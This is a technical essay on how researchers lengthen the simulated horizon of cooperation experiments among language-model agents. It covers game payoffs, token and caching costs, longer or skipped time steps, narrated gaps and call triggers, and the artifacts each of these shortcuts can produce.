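# Techniques for extending simulated time horizons in agent cooperation experiments

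## Why long cooperation experiments cost so much

A cooperation experiment with language-model agents simulates a group of agents that repeatedly choose between keeping something for themselves and sharing it with others. Each agent is run by a large language model, a program that generates text in response to text. Researchers use these experiments to study how groups of AI systems might behave, and sometimes as a stand-in for groups of people. Most of the experiments end after a few dozen decisions per agent, because each decision needs another call to the model, and the calls get longer as the agents' history grows.

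An agent is a language model plus the software around it. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so every prompt the software sends must include whatever the agent is supposed to know: its role, the rules, the state of the world and some record of the past. That record is the agent's memory. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) established the usual design with Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents. Each agent had a "memory stream", a complete log of its experiences in plain language. Because the models of 2023 could not process an agent's whole past at once, a retrieval program picked out the entries that were recent, important and relevant. The shared world is ordinary program code that tracks where agents are and what they own, and carries out their choices.

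Simulations of this kind are much older than language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces them back to agents with hand-written rules. One of their most influential results, according to the survey, is Axelrod's 1986 finding that cooperation and norms can emerge among self-interested agents.

### The games

The payoffs turn a simulated society into a cooperation experiment. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. With the usual numbers, both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

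The public goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of N players receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor between 1 and N and divides it equally. With ten players and a factor of 2, a coin in the pot is worth two coins to the group but only a fifth of a coin to the player who gave it. If each player starts with ten coins and everyone gives everything, each ends with 20 coins. If one player gives nothing and the other nine give everything, the free rider ends with 28.

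Repeating a game can make cooperation worthwhile, depending on the discount factor δ, which is the weight a player gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. In a game without a fixed end, δ can also stand for the probability that another round follows. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma cooperate until one defects, and defect forever after that. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ), and defecting at once is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperating is at least as good when δ is one half or more. A game that continues with probability 0.99 lasts 100 rounds on average, which is longer than most published experiments with language models. Ending the game at a round the agents know in advance doesn't solve this, because it removes the future rounds that made cooperation worthwhile.

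Several processes that matter for cooperation are slow, and a short run can miss them:

- Reputation forms once agents have seen or heard enough of each other to predict behavior. In *Project Sid* (2024), a study of agents in the video game Minecraft, agents judged each other's likeability more accurately the longer they had interacted.
- Retaliation takes at least an offense and a response, and a feud or a reconciliation may take many rounds more.
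- Norms have to spread through the group, and then survive the first members who break them.
- Resource depletion can stay invisible for a long time, as when a fishery yields good catches until shortly before it collapses.

### Three meanings of "horizon"

An experiment's length, or horizon, can be measured by the number of decisions each agent makes, the time that passes for the agents (simulated time), or the time that passes for the researchers (real time). Published runs rank differently depending on the measure. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) kept its agents on New York time, so simulated and real time coincide. *Agentopia* (2026) simulated ten years. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (Luo, 2026) ran a small version of the same system on a single graphics card.

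| Run | Agents | Decisions per agent | Simulated time | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallville, Park and colleagues | 25 | about 130 to 380 (estimate) | 2 days | several days |
| *Project Sid* | 50 | no single count, since parts of an agent run in parallel | 12 days | about 4 hours |
| Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues | 10 | about 4,000 actions (two Claude agents) | 15 days | 15 days |
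| *Agentopia* | 100 | 520 weekly plans, plus activities | 10 years | – |
| Small Agentopia port, Luo | 5 | about 880 recorded activities | 1 year | 33 to 40 hours |

The decision counts are rough and do not all measure the same thing. The Smallville figure assumes 16 waking hours a day and one decision for every planned item of 5 to 15 minutes. Even so, the ranking of the experiments changes from column to column. Smallville took longer than Project Sid in real time but covered a sixth as much simulated time. Luo's port covered 24 times as much simulated time as Emergence World, with less than a quarter as many actions per agent.

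Reputation and retaliation depend on encounters, so the number of decisions is usually the relevant horizon for both. Two agents who meet only twice in a simulated year have little chance to build reputations or retaliate. Simulated time matters more for processes that the simulation advances without any action by the agents, such as forest regrowth.

Most current runs are short by any of these measures. *Sentipolis* (2026) covers 12 simulated hours in 36 steps, where each step advances the simulation's clock once. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) allows at most 80 steps.

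### The Energy Society, a typical current design

Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, ran five agents through 30 rounds, each representing one day in which the agents play the game once. Each agent runs on a different small open model and has a stock of energy, which it spends on every token it generates. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, that companies use to measure and price model use. Larger models use more energy per token. Each call uses 0.015 times the number of tokens times the square root of the model's size, which ranges from 4 to 9. Agents earn energy by answering exam questions, offered as jobs worth 200, 500 or 800 units. An agent whose energy reaches zero shuts down, and only a donation can restart it.

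Each round begins with a discussion phase, in which every active agent recommends an action to each agent, including itself. In the decision phase, each agent independently chooses whether to attempt a job, donate or do nothing. Agents that chose a job try to solve it in the action phase. Each agent therefore makes at most three model calls per round, and a run takes at most 450. With six variants, two goals and five random seeds, the study needed 60 runs and at most 27,000 calls.

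In the baseline, agents told to maximize their own energy never donated. When told to maximize the group's total, one of the small agents used 29% of its actions to donate. Nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which used energy fastest and still shut down in every run. Some of the small donors then ran out of energy themselves.

Each prompt contains the agent's own last ten rounds and the five latest entries for every other agent, so the history window (the number of most recent rounds an agent can read word for word) is ten for its own actions. When Hansen and colleagues removed memory altogether, hard jobs rose from 38% to 57% of attempts under the selfish goal and from 36% to 58% under the group goal, plausibly because the agents no longer saw their earlier failures.

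Thirty rounds are enough to show that the instruction matters, but they provide weaker evidence about whether selfish agents would ever learn to rescue each other. A rescued agent could repay its donor later, which might make donating worthwhile even for an agent that cares only about its own energy, but this exchange could take far more than 30 rounds to develop. The short memory also makes it harder, because by round 16 the record of a rescue in round 5 has dropped out of every prompt.

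### The cost of rereading a growing record

The obvious remedy is to run for longer and let the agents read everything. Take ten agents that play 1,000 daily rounds of a public goods game, where each round adds 500 tokens to a shared record: who gave what, what came back, perhaps a short message from each agent. (This is the running example from here on.)

Write N for the number of agents, T for the number of rounds and h for the new tokens per round. In round t the record is h·t tokens long, and all N agents read it from the beginning. The total input over the run is

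N·h·(1 + 2 + … + T) = N·h·T(T + 1)/2.

For the running example, this is 10 × 500 × 1,000 × 1,001 / 2, or about 2.5 billion tokens. The final record is only 500,000 tokens long, so the agents read each token about 5,000 times on average. The total grows almost with the square of the number of rounds, so a run twice as long requires about four times as many tokens, and the last 293 rounds require as many as the first 707. If each agent instead reads only the last ten rounds, or 5,000 tokens per round, the total is 10 × 1,000 × 5,000, or 50 million tokens. This is a fiftieth of the full amount and grows only in proportion to the number of rounds.

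Measurements from two studies fit this picture reasonably well. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of values in agent communities, used 1.26 billion input tokens and 58 million output tokens, a ratio of about 22 to 1, over 312 runs that averaged 46 steps. One full run of the running example would need about twice as many input tokens as that entire study. The simulator in *User Behavior Simulation with Large Language Model based Agents* (2023) slowed down at an accelerating rate as the rounds went on, and its developers suspected that accumulating information was the cause.

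*AgentEconomist* (2026), a system for economic simulations, provides some evidence to the contrary, reporting token use that rises roughly in proportion to the number of households and iterations. But its representative workflow has only five of each, and the effect of a growing record would be hard to see over so few iterations. The formula applies to designs in which agents reread everything, not to those that fix the amount read per call and so limit the agents' memory.

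Even short runs were expensive in 2023. *Lyfe Agents* (2023) estimates that simulating two days of Smallville cost at least $2,000, or $2.50 per agent per waking hour.

### What prompt caching changes

When each prompt includes a growing record, almost all of that record repeats the previous prompt, and model companies now charge much less for repeated text. With prompt caching, when a prompt opens with the same text as a recent one, the company's servers reuse the stored computation for that opening. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports that between 91.5% and 97.1% of input tokens came from the cache for a robot-control agent that resent its growing context at every turn. In the running example, the share could reach 99.8%.

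The table uses list prices from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), in force since August 31, 2026, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. It covers only input costs, including the 25% surcharge both companies add when they first store new text.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | Running example without caching | Running example with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
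| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $0.25 | $25,000 | $690 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1.00 | $42,600 | $4,350 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 | $0.20 | $5,000 | $510 |

GPT-6 Astra costs the most because OpenAI doubles its input rates for prompts above 272,000 tokens, a length the record passes after round 544. Once caching works, a cheaper model saves little. Fresh input costs a fifth as much on Sonnet 5 as on Fable 5.1, but cached input costs nearly the same on both.

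Caching also reduces the savings from a short history. At full price on Fable 5.1, the window of 5,000 tokens costs $500, not far below the $690 for the complete record. Caching helps little between rounds with a moving window, because the oldest entry drops out each time and the prompt no longer opens with the same text. Within a round, the ten agents can still share one stored copy if the shared record comes first in the prompt and the first call finishes before the others begin. That would reduce the window's cost to about $75.

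Anthropic keeps a stored prompt for only five minutes or, at a higher charge, an hour, so a researcher who plays one round per real day would lose the discount and pay for the whole record again each day. A clock or status line at the top of the prompt has a similar effect, because everything after the first changed word is charged as new.

Caching also doesn't shorten the prompt, and every model has a context limit, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once. OpenAI sets the maximum input for GPT-6 Astra at 922,000 tokens, which the record in the running example would exceed after round 1,844. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a limit of 200,000 tokens, which the record would reach by round 400. Smaller setups reach their limits sooner. One of Luo's three runs stopped in its 51st simulated week when a prompt hit the limit of 24,576 tokens, even though the software was already summarizing older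 weeks.

### Where the savings can come from

The cost of a run is the number of model calls times the tokens per call times the price per token. Techniques for extending the horizon differ in which of these they reduce.

Longer or skipped time steps reduce the number of rounds needed to simulate a given period. If the ten agents met weekly, 1,000 days would take 143 rounds and about 51 million tokens, assuming a week still adds only 500 tokens to the record. A trigger, the rule that decides whether an agent gets a model call at a given step, reduces the number of calls without changing the length of the time step. A history window or a layered summary reduces the tokens per call by shortening the history. A layered summary keeps recent events in full, older ones in short summaries and the oldest in still shorter ones.

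A surrogate is a cheaper model or rule that makes decisions in place of a language-model agent, which lowers the price per decision, sometimes almost to nothing. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) says one run of a thousand-agent society takes tens of dollars and tens of hours, and replaces each agent with a small formula fitted to a few hundred to a few thousand model answers. Checkpoints, which are saved copies of everything needed to resume a simulation from one moment, save money across runs. Researchers can start several branches from one checkpoint, often changing one thing in each, and pay for the shared early history only once. Running agents for weeks or months in real time saves no money by itself, and Akkil and colleagues chose cheaper models so they could afford to run theirs for 15 days.

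All of these are compared with a full run, in which every agent gets a model call at every step and reads its history, shortened only as the stated design specifies. A shortcut is any change that makes a long run cheaper than that. Shortcuts can produce artifacts, which are results caused by the shortcut rather than by the agents or their situation. Suppose the ten agents have a history window of ten rounds, and one of them contributes nothing in round 20. The others respond by contributing less. By round 31 no prompt mentions the offense any more, and contributions recover. This looks like forgiveness in the data, but the same agents might have kept punishing for another hundred rounds if they had seen the full record.

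## Longer time steps and skipped time

An experimenter can simulate a thousand days in fewer than a thousand rounds. Each step can represent a week or a year, the clock can jump to the next event, or a new scene can open with "three months later" and a paragraph about what happened in between. These methods involve different assumptions about the time they leave out, and they give the agents different information about it.

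| Method | What the software computes | What the experimenter assumes | What the agents read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer step | One decision per agent, with payoffs and other changes added up over the whole period | No agent would have changed its decision partway through | The length of the step, and totals or a short log for it |
| Jump to the next event | Changes that follow fixed rules, such as regrowth or interest, up to the time of the event | No agent would have acted before the event | The new date and the event |
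| Narrated gap | A language model's account of the period, and changes to balances that match it | The account resembles what the agents would have done | The account, as part of their own past |

Longer steps reduce the number of model calls. If the ten agents in the running example meet weekly, they make 1,430 decisions instead of 10,000. How much input this saves depends on how much of each week goes into the shared record. If the record keeps all seven days in full, at 3,500 tokens a week, the total input is 360 million tokens, about seven times as much as with 500 tokens a week.

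Skipping idle time can shorten a run by hours but saves few model calls, since idle agents make none. It can still lower costs, because rounds run within minutes of each other keep the caching discount.

### A week at a time in Agentopia

*Agentopia* covers ten simulated years with 100 agents by moving forward a week at a time. *Agentopia* contrasts this with earlier agent societies, which typically covered days. Luo, whose small port keeps the same weekly loop, lists five stages:

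1. **Planning.** Each agent plans its week, with one slot per day for something it does alone. The same activity can fill several weekdays.
2. **Contact and scheduling.** Agents get in touch with each other and arrange what they will do together.
3. **Activity.** The agents carry out their plans.
4. **Review.** Each agent looks back on the week. Its diaries from recent weeks appear in later prompts.
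5. **Settlement.** The software calculates rewards, which are meant to track the agent's well-being.

A full run of *Agentopia* takes 567,000 model calls and 13.7 billion tokens, according to a summary of the paper. With 100 agents and ten simulated years, that is 567 calls per agent per year, or about 11 a week, at roughly 24,000 tokens per call. If planning and review take one call each per week, about nine remain for contacts, meetings, daily activities and settlement. Some calls may go to the model that plays the environment, so 567 is best treated as an upper limit on the number of times an agent is prompted for a decision each year. At Smallville's pace, the same run would have needed roughly 24 to 69 million decisions, or about 40 to 120 times as many calls.

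The weekly plan matters most for cooperation because it limits how often agents can adapt. An agent whose neighbor lets it down on Tuesday can react in a conversation that week, if one is scheduled, but it can change its plans in response to what it has learned only 52 times a year.

Luo's port can split each day into four blocks (night, morning, afternoon and evening), and the agent plans an activity or rest for each. Luo compared this finer division with the original single slot over ten weeks, with five agents and the same memory system in both runs. The four-block version produced 2.72 times as many activity records per agent per week. Exact duplicates fell from 57.6% to 10.1%. These are records of solo activities that repeat the same agent's earlier text word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Incomplete records became more common for all five agents.

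The comparison shows that a log from a coarse simulation can make agents' behavior look much more settled than their choices justify. If a single plan generates five identical evenings of helping a neighbor, an analyst who counts records will find a steady habit of helping, even though the agent made only one choice. The comparison doesn't establish that finer time steps make agents' behavior more varied, because each condition was run only once, with no fixed random seed, and the single-slot design encourages duplicates by letting one planned activity recur through the week. Repetition had other causes too. In short preliminary tests, the agents' weekly reflections became identical paragraphs after three to five weeks, and Luo no longer saw this after randomizing the review questions.

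### How merging rounds changes incentives

A longer step can also change the game. Suppose two players of the prisoner's dilemma still receive payoffs daily but choose a move only once every k days and repeat it until the next choice. If δ is the daily discount factor, each payoff for a k-day block is the daily payoff multiplied by 1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1), so the ratios between payoffs stay the same. But the discount factor from one choice to the next falls from δ to δ^k. Permanent retaliation sustains cooperation in the daily game when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half, so with k-day steps δ^k must be at least one half.

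At δ = 0.9, the condition holds for six merged days (δ^k = 0.53) but fails for seven (δ^k = 0.48), because a defector now collects the higher payoff for the whole block before anyone can respond. With six merged days, a defector gains 2 points a day for six days, worth 9.4 points after discounting, then loses 2 points a day forever, worth 10.6. With seven, the gain is 10.4 and the loss is 9.6.

In the ten-player public goods game, a lone free rider ends with 28 coins, while each player ends with 20 under full cooperation and 10 under general defection. The threshold is therefore (28 − 20)/(28 − 10), or about 0.44. The table gives the longest step at which permanent retaliation can still sustain cooperation.

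| Daily discount factor δ | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game, ten players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 6 days | 7 days |
| 0.95 | 13 days | 15 days |
| 0.99 | 68 days | 80 days |

With a daily discount factor δ of 0.99, weekly meetings only slightly weaken the incentive to cooperate, since the factor between choices is still 0.93. With yearly meetings it would be about 0.03, and no threat of future punishment could make cooperation worthwhile. An experimenter who moved from daily to yearly steps and saw cooperation collapse might blame the agents' shortsightedness, when the longer step had removed their reason to cooperate.

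All this assumes that players maximize discounted payoffs. Language models may well not, and some will keep cooperating where the formula gives them no reason to. The calculation is still useful before a run for checking whether the merged game poses the same problem as the original.

The opposite mistake is to rename the step without adjusting the game. Suppose a daily game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, and the experimenter relabels the rounds as weeks but keeps the 1% chance. The game now lasts 100 weeks on average instead of 100 days, and cooperation looks better than it should for a given length of simulated time. To keep the original duration, the chance of ending must rise to 1 − 0.99^7, or 6.8% per week.

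Experimenters can keep most of the reduction in model calls by asking each agent for a conditional plan, such as "give ten coins a day, but stop the day after anyone gives less than five." The software then plays the seven days one by one and applies the plans. Retaliation can again follow an offense within a day, so the relevant discount factor is close to δ, even though each agent still gets only one call a week. However, agents can respond only to situations they thought of in advance, and a plan written on Monday will rarely include a response to an apology on Thursday.

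Longer steps delay repair as much as they delay punishment. An offense, a response, an apology and a return to cooperation take at least four choices, or four days in the daily game and four weeks in the weekly one. An accidental defection also lasts the whole step. Feuds therefore tend to last longer in simulated time in the merged game, even if the agents are just as forgiving.

Shared resources add another problem, because they keep changing while the agents' choices stay fixed. For example, a village might take 15 tons of fish a month from a stock of 100 tons, with the remaining stock growing by 10% after each catch. After three months the stock is down to 78 tons, and villagers who meet monthly have had three chances to notice and cut back. If they set the catch once a year instead, the stock runs out in the tenth month. The collapse would look like a tragedy of the commons, in which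 people ruin a shared resource by pursuing their own interests, even though the same villagers might have saved the fishery if they had met more often.

### Can one conversation stand for a year?

The arithmetic above concerns choices and payoffs, but it is less clear what a long step means when agents also talk. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025) object in *Too Human to Model* that conversation has a natural speed, which a yearly step does not reflect.

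Zeng and colleagues base their argument on a thought experiment using the Bass model, a simple 1969 model of how new products spread. In its agent-based form, a person has some probability of adopting a product because of advertising, and another that rises with the share of neighbors who already have it. One step often stands for a year, which works because the rule only summarizes a year's influences. They then imagine replacing the rule with 100 language-model agents, among them an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony, who talk once a year. A conversation takes minutes, so it is unclear whether one can represent a whole year's change of mind. Simulating all of a year's conversations would avoid this problem, but the cost would be unmanageable and most of the text would be trivial.

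A second difficulty is that Novy and Stony meet only once a year, so the experimenter can't let them spend the meeting talking about the weather. The prompt has to direct them to the product, and something has to stop the conversation after a set number of turns. The more the experimenter steers the meeting, the more the outcome reflects that steering. A cooperation experiment has the same problem if agents get one short discussion per simulated year and are told to discuss contributions. Real neighbors may go for months without raising the subject, and that silence can affect whether cooperation survives.

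Zeng and colleagues suggest, as a possible defense, that most interactions barely affect anyone's outlook and that contact itself may matter more than what people say. This is plausible for adopting a gadget, but I would not apply it to cooperation, where a few bad encounters can matter more than all the others combined. If one conversation in 50 leads to a serious quarrel, two neighbors who talk weekly have a 65% chance of at least one quarrel in a year. If the simulation represents the year with a single conversation, the chance is 2%.

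Long time steps can suit decisions that are made once a year, such as a government's fishing quotas or an association's vote on next year's dues. If the step matches the interval at which the parties would decide anyway, only the discussion around each decision is compressed, and the year's payoffs can be added up. This works for a public goods game with annual contributions, but not for simulations of friendship or trust, because a long step leaves out the encounters that change the relationship. Agentopia is somewhere in between, with a handful of encounters representing each week.

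Zeng and colleagues do not run a simulation, so their argument establishes that a yearly conversation needs a justification, but not how large the error is. An experimenter can measure the error by simulating the same few months once with daily steps and once with weekly steps.

### Jumping to the next event

A clock that jumps from event to event avoids part of this problem, because it skips only the time between encounters and leaves each encounter at its natural length. The software keeps a list of future events in chronological order. It moves the clock to the earliest one, calculates any changes that fixed rules have produced since the last event, and passes the event to the agents it concerns. Their actions may add new events to the list. If two agents agree to meet in 12 days and nothing else is due before then, the clock covers the 12 days in a single jump.

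*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) uses this design for a very large society. Every interaction goes through an event queue, and agents' actions create further events. Separate operations handle changes between events, such as fading memories or a drifting environment.

In principle, such a jump loses nothing if no agent would have acted during the 12 days, because simulating each day would lead to the same point. But the list contains only what a rule or an agent has put there, so the jump can skip actions that nobody scheduled. For example, an agent who is owed money might get annoyed one evening and call the debtor, but if no event falls on that evening, the call never happens. Letting agents schedule their own reminders can partly fix this.

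Agents that use real software raise another difficulty because their work takes real time. An ordinary next-event clock could jump to tomorrow's deadline while the agent is still running a program today. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing AI assistants over simulated weeks, therefore combines two clocks. While the agent or a background job is working, simulated time passes at the speed of real time. Once everything is idle, the clock jumps to the next scheduled event. A software layer also intercepts the agent's programs' requests for the system time and returns simulated time, so the date in the prompt, the computer's clock and the timestamps on stored memories all agree.

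Skipping time saves a lot of real time. Across 100 runs of a benchmark that simulates 30 workdays over 40 calendar days, the median run took 5.9 hours. In one run that Jung and colleagues traced in detail, 70 jumps covered 39.5 of the 40 days in 22 seconds of real time, and the agent's work took up nearly all of the remaining 11 hours.

They also compared runs with jumps to runs without them, a check that few long-horizon studies make on their shortcuts. They took 50 scenarios from GAIA-2, a benchmark in which messages and other events can arrive while the agent is working, and ran each one seven times on the original system, seven times on SCLATE without jumps and seven times on SCLATE with jumps. Every event arrived in the right order and within two seconds of its scheduled time. Pass rates overlapped, and an SCLATE run differed from a GAIA-2 run of the same scenario about as often as two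 runs on the same system differed from each other. This is good evidence that skipping idle time is harmless for a single agent in a short scenario. But the jumps compressed those runs by a factor of 4.3 at most, and small timing differences have many more ways to grow when a society of agents interacts over months.

### When response speed uses up simulated time

On SCLATE's clock, an agent that takes 20 seconds to answer uses up 20 simulated seconds. Jung and colleagues point out that their GAIA-2 scores therefore partly reflect how fast the agent's software and the model's server respond. In one scenario, the agent reports its chosen day to the user, four friends reply to an invitation between 107 and 200 seconds later, and the agent has to book a cab and create a calendar entry within set time limits. It did so 17.5 seconds after the first reply and 12.9 seconds after the last. A model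 that made the same decisions more slowly could have missed the limits.

In a cooperation experiment, a difference in response speed could be mistaken for a difference in character. Suppose two agents harvest from the same forest whenever they like, one running on a model that answers in 5 seconds and the other on a model that takes 15. The faster agent can harvest three times as often, so it looks greedier even if both would take the same amount given equal turns. On a day when the faster model's servers are busy, the slower agent might look greedier instead.

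Messages can also arrive while an agent is in the middle of a series of tool calls, as 36% of notifications did in the GAIA-2 runs with the agent software Claude Code. Server load could then determine whether an apology arrives before or after the agent retaliates.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) separates simulated time from real time. The benchmark puts an agent in a simulated company for one workday, with other language models playing its colleagues. Each of the agent's turns takes exactly 30 simulated seconds, regardless of which model is used or how long it takes to respond. The colleagues' turns and events in the world take no simulated time. Missed deadlines therefore reflect poor ordering or judgment rather than slow responses. The design also makes runs easier to compare, because the same actions at the same simulated times always trigger the same scripted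 events.

When every turn advances the clock by the same amount, reading a long contract takes no more simulated time than reading a one-line message, and thinking takes none. When Barres and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort, failures from signing off early or waiting past a deadline fell by about half. On a real-time clock, the extra thinking would have used up part of the workday. Barres and colleagues give the same reason for caution about their human comparison, in which professionals did the workdays on a clock running eight times faster than real time and had to read everything at their own pace.

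CoworkerBench can let colleagues take turns that use no simulated time because only one agent is under study. In a society where every agent is a subject, giving such turns to only some agents would be unfair. One solution is to give each agent its own "busy until" time, add a fixed amount to it for every turn the agent takes, and always let the agent with the earliest time go next. This problem doesn't arise in games where everyone chooses at once, such as the running example, because the software waits for all ten answers before it moves the clock. A slow model then makes the experiment take longer to run but doesn't put any agent at a disadvantage.

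### Narrated gaps

A narrated gap covers a long period with the fewest model calls. Simulating ninety days of the running example would take 900 calls, but a language model can write an account of the same period in one. The software gives this narrator the current state and the record so far, prompts it to describe what happened over the next three months, and adds the answer to the agents' memories. The software must also update the simulation's state to match the account. If the account mentions a repaid loan, for example, the software must move the money from one balance to the other.

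The simplest way to skip time is to change the date without describing what happened in between, but agents can misread even that. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) describes a test for this that keeps an assistant's history fixed and changes only the current date, setting it to 15 days or 1 day before a planned event, or 30 or 120 days after it. The history contains a plan to rest tonight and continue preparing the next day, which is long out of date at the later points.

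The same setup would suit a cooperation experiment. If one agent has promised to repay another "tomorrow" and the clock then jumps three months, the creditor could conclude that the debtor broke the promise, even though the debtor never had a turn to repay. The prompt therefore needs to include the new date and whether anyone could act in the meantime.

Adding an account of the skipped time removes this ambiguity but creates a worse problem, because the narrator may determine the result. If the account says that the group kept contributing despite some grumbling, the agents read this as their own past, and many will keep contributing. The contributions recorded after the gap are then largely due to a sentence that no agent helped produce. Zeng and colleagues describe a related weakness, in which an agent adopts a product because another agent reminds it of a shared experience that never happened.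 Narrating a gap adds such experiences to the official record, so even an agent that checked its memory would find them confirmed.

A long series of narrated gaps could also become monotonous. *AutoPersonas* (Li, 2026) describes a failure called self-locking in simulations of a continuing life, where each new event is plausible by itself but the life as a whole collapses. Luo ran into a similar problem on a smaller scale. A language model in the port judges each week's effect on the agents' health, and the software adds one of 48 emotional cues to the prompt each week to keep the judgments from sounding like a template. Repetitive narration would make a society look stable for reasons unrelated to its members.

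Narration is safest for events outside the game, such as a drought, an illness or a newcomer, which the software can draw from a list with fixed probabilities. If the narrator has to describe what the agents themselves did, the experimenter can have it write several accounts of the same skipped period and continue the experiment from each. If later contributions depend mainly on which account the agents read, the results reflect the narrator's choices rather than the agents' own tendency to cooperate.

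## Calling the language model only at some decisions

A simulation can also keep its clock at the normal pace, rather than jumping to the next event, and skip the model call at most steps. In the running example, the software would still play all 1,000 rounds and pay the agents after each one, but it would call the model for an agent only when that agent's trigger fires. In all other rounds, a default rule would act for the agent, for instance by repeating its last contribution.

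Simulating large populations is hardly practical if every decision requires a model call. In *GenWorld*, a simulation of a Japanese city, Li, Lan and colleagues (2026) calculate that 200,000 residents each making a decision every 15 minutes would need 19.2 million model calls per simulated day. One plan per resident per day would need 200,000 calls.

Most of these designs share the same loop:

```
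for each round:
    for each agent:
        x = observe(agent)
        if trigger(agent, x):
            action = call_model(agent, x);  source = "model"
            last_seen[agent] = x
        else:
            action = default(agent, x);     source = "default"
        record(round, agent, x, action, source)
    play all actions at once
```

The record has to include the source of each action, because an analyst can't tell from the contributions alone whether they came from the model or the default. GenWorld also records whether each action passed a validity check and, if not, which fallback replaced it.

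The simplest trigger is a fixed schedule, such as one call per agent every tenth round, which cuts the number of calls by 90%. In a group of ten agents, if all of them decide in the same round, this weakens the incentive to cooperate just as merging ten rounds into one would. If a different agent decides each round, the others can respond to its choice one to nine rounds later.

### Routines that run until something interrupts them

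Agents in GenWorld follow a daily plan, a sequence of broad intentions (home, duty, leisure and maintenance) drawn from six weekday or six weekend templates. Ordinary code turns the intentions into activities, picks places for them and checks that each one is feasible. If a check fails or an outside event makes the plan impossible, the agent goes home and stays there until the next planning time. For the full city, Li and colleagues instead draw the plans from a table of stored model answers, a kind of surrogate.

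A fallback like this is harmless in a study of commuting, but it could distort a cooperation experiment. An agent that goes home because its plan contained an error looks the same in the data as one that has withdrawn from the community. If the fallback in a public goods game is to contribute nothing, every badly formatted answer counts as free riding.

*GATSim* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2025) lets agents revise their plans during the day. Its 70 agents travel around a small road and metro network, and can reconsider while they wait at a junction or a stop, at intervals during an activity, and when an activity ends. To revise a plan, an agent perceives the current traffic, then retrieves its original plan, earlier revisions and related memories. It can then talk to other agents before deciding whether to continue, change its route or departure time, or replace the plan.

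This flexibility requires many tokens. Each GATSim agent used about a million per simulated day, compared with an average of about 250,000 per agent per day in a full run of the running example. It also led to broken agreements. Parents sometimes agreed on who would collect a child from school, and then one of them revised the day's plan without renegotiating. In a cooperation experiment this would look like a broken promise, although the other parent may just not have had a model call at the right moment. One remedy is for any revision that affects a shared commitment to also fire the other party's trigger.

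*Lyfe Agents* uses a model call to choose an activity, such as talking, and then continues it until a low-compute test ends it. The test can be a time limit or, in a conversation, a check for repetition. The agents still use the model to generate what they say, but not to decide at every step whether to keep talking. Agents that made a fresh choice at every step left conversations three times faster but were no better at solving a simulated murder, so the extra calls helped little with that task. The comparison also shows that how long agents interact can depend heavily on how often the software lets them stop.

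### A decline too slow for the trigger

A trigger can also respond to importance or surprise. An importance trigger fires when an event scores above some threshold, for example when another agent sends a direct message or a large sum goes missing. Scoring must take little compute, or it will use up the compute saved by skipping model calls. A surprise trigger fires when the world differs from what the agent expected. In the simplest version, the agent expects no change, so any change fires the trigger.

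Suppose the ten agents each contribute 10 coins, and by default each agent gives 0.2 coins less than the group's average in the previous round, as a cautious player might to avoid giving more than the others. The trigger fires if the average contribution changes by more than 1 coin.

If the trigger compares each round with the one before, it never fires, because the change is always 0.2. Contributions reach zero after 50 rounds. The data look like the gradual erosion of cooperation that a researcher might well expect, even though no agent has made a decision.

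If the trigger instead compares the latest round with what the agent saw at its last model call, small changes add up. The average has fallen by exactly 1 coin after five rounds, which is not enough to fire the trigger, and by 1.2 coins after six. The trigger therefore fires every sixth round, and the agents get eight chances to stop the decline before contributions reach zero. Calling the model every sixth round for all 1,000 rounds would reduce the input from 2.5 billion tokens to about 420 million.

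The better comparison can still create an artifact. If the agents restore their contributions to 10 whenever the language model is called, the data will show a repeating cycle of slow decline and sudden recovery. The cycle's length depends on the threshold, so a researcher can check for the artifact by raising the threshold and seeing whether the cycle gets longer.

A trigger based on the average contribution can also miss a free rider. If one agent stops contributing and the other nine keep giving 10 coins, the average falls from 10 to 9. The trigger fires only when the change is more than 1 coin, so the agent can keep free riding indefinitely. Tracking each agent's contribution would catch this case, but it would still miss events that the designer didn't include in the trigger, such as an insulting message sent with a full contribution.

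The experimenter can let the agents make part of this choice. At each call, an agent could state what it expects and which conditions should trigger its next call, such as "anyone gives less than 8" or "the average falls below 9.5". The software then checks these conditions every round, which takes almost no computation. As with conditional weekly plans, this covers only changes the agent thought of in advance.

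### Agents that choose when to wake

An agent can also set the time of its next call. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (Shirani and Bayati, 2025) used this design for about 20,000 simulated social media users before an election. When an agent logs in, it sees up to five posts, reacts to them, reports how likely it is to vote, and states when it will log in next. The software adds a random amount to that time to represent unexpected interruptions, and calls the agent again only at the resulting time.

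In the last round before the election, between 3,719 and 3,898 agents were active, so the design avoided about four fifths of the calls. The 25 runs still took more than 3 million calls, about 120,000 each.

Letting agents choose when to log in affects who gets measured. Agents reported their voting intentions only when they logged in, so the average for any round leaves out everyone who was away. If a message made enthusiastic agents return sooner, the average would rise even if nobody changed their mind. The number of active agents hardly varied between versions of the experiment, which suggests that this effect was small, although the mix of agents could still have differed. Shirani and Bayati avoided the problem for the main result, the vote itself, by calling the language model for every eligible agent on election day.

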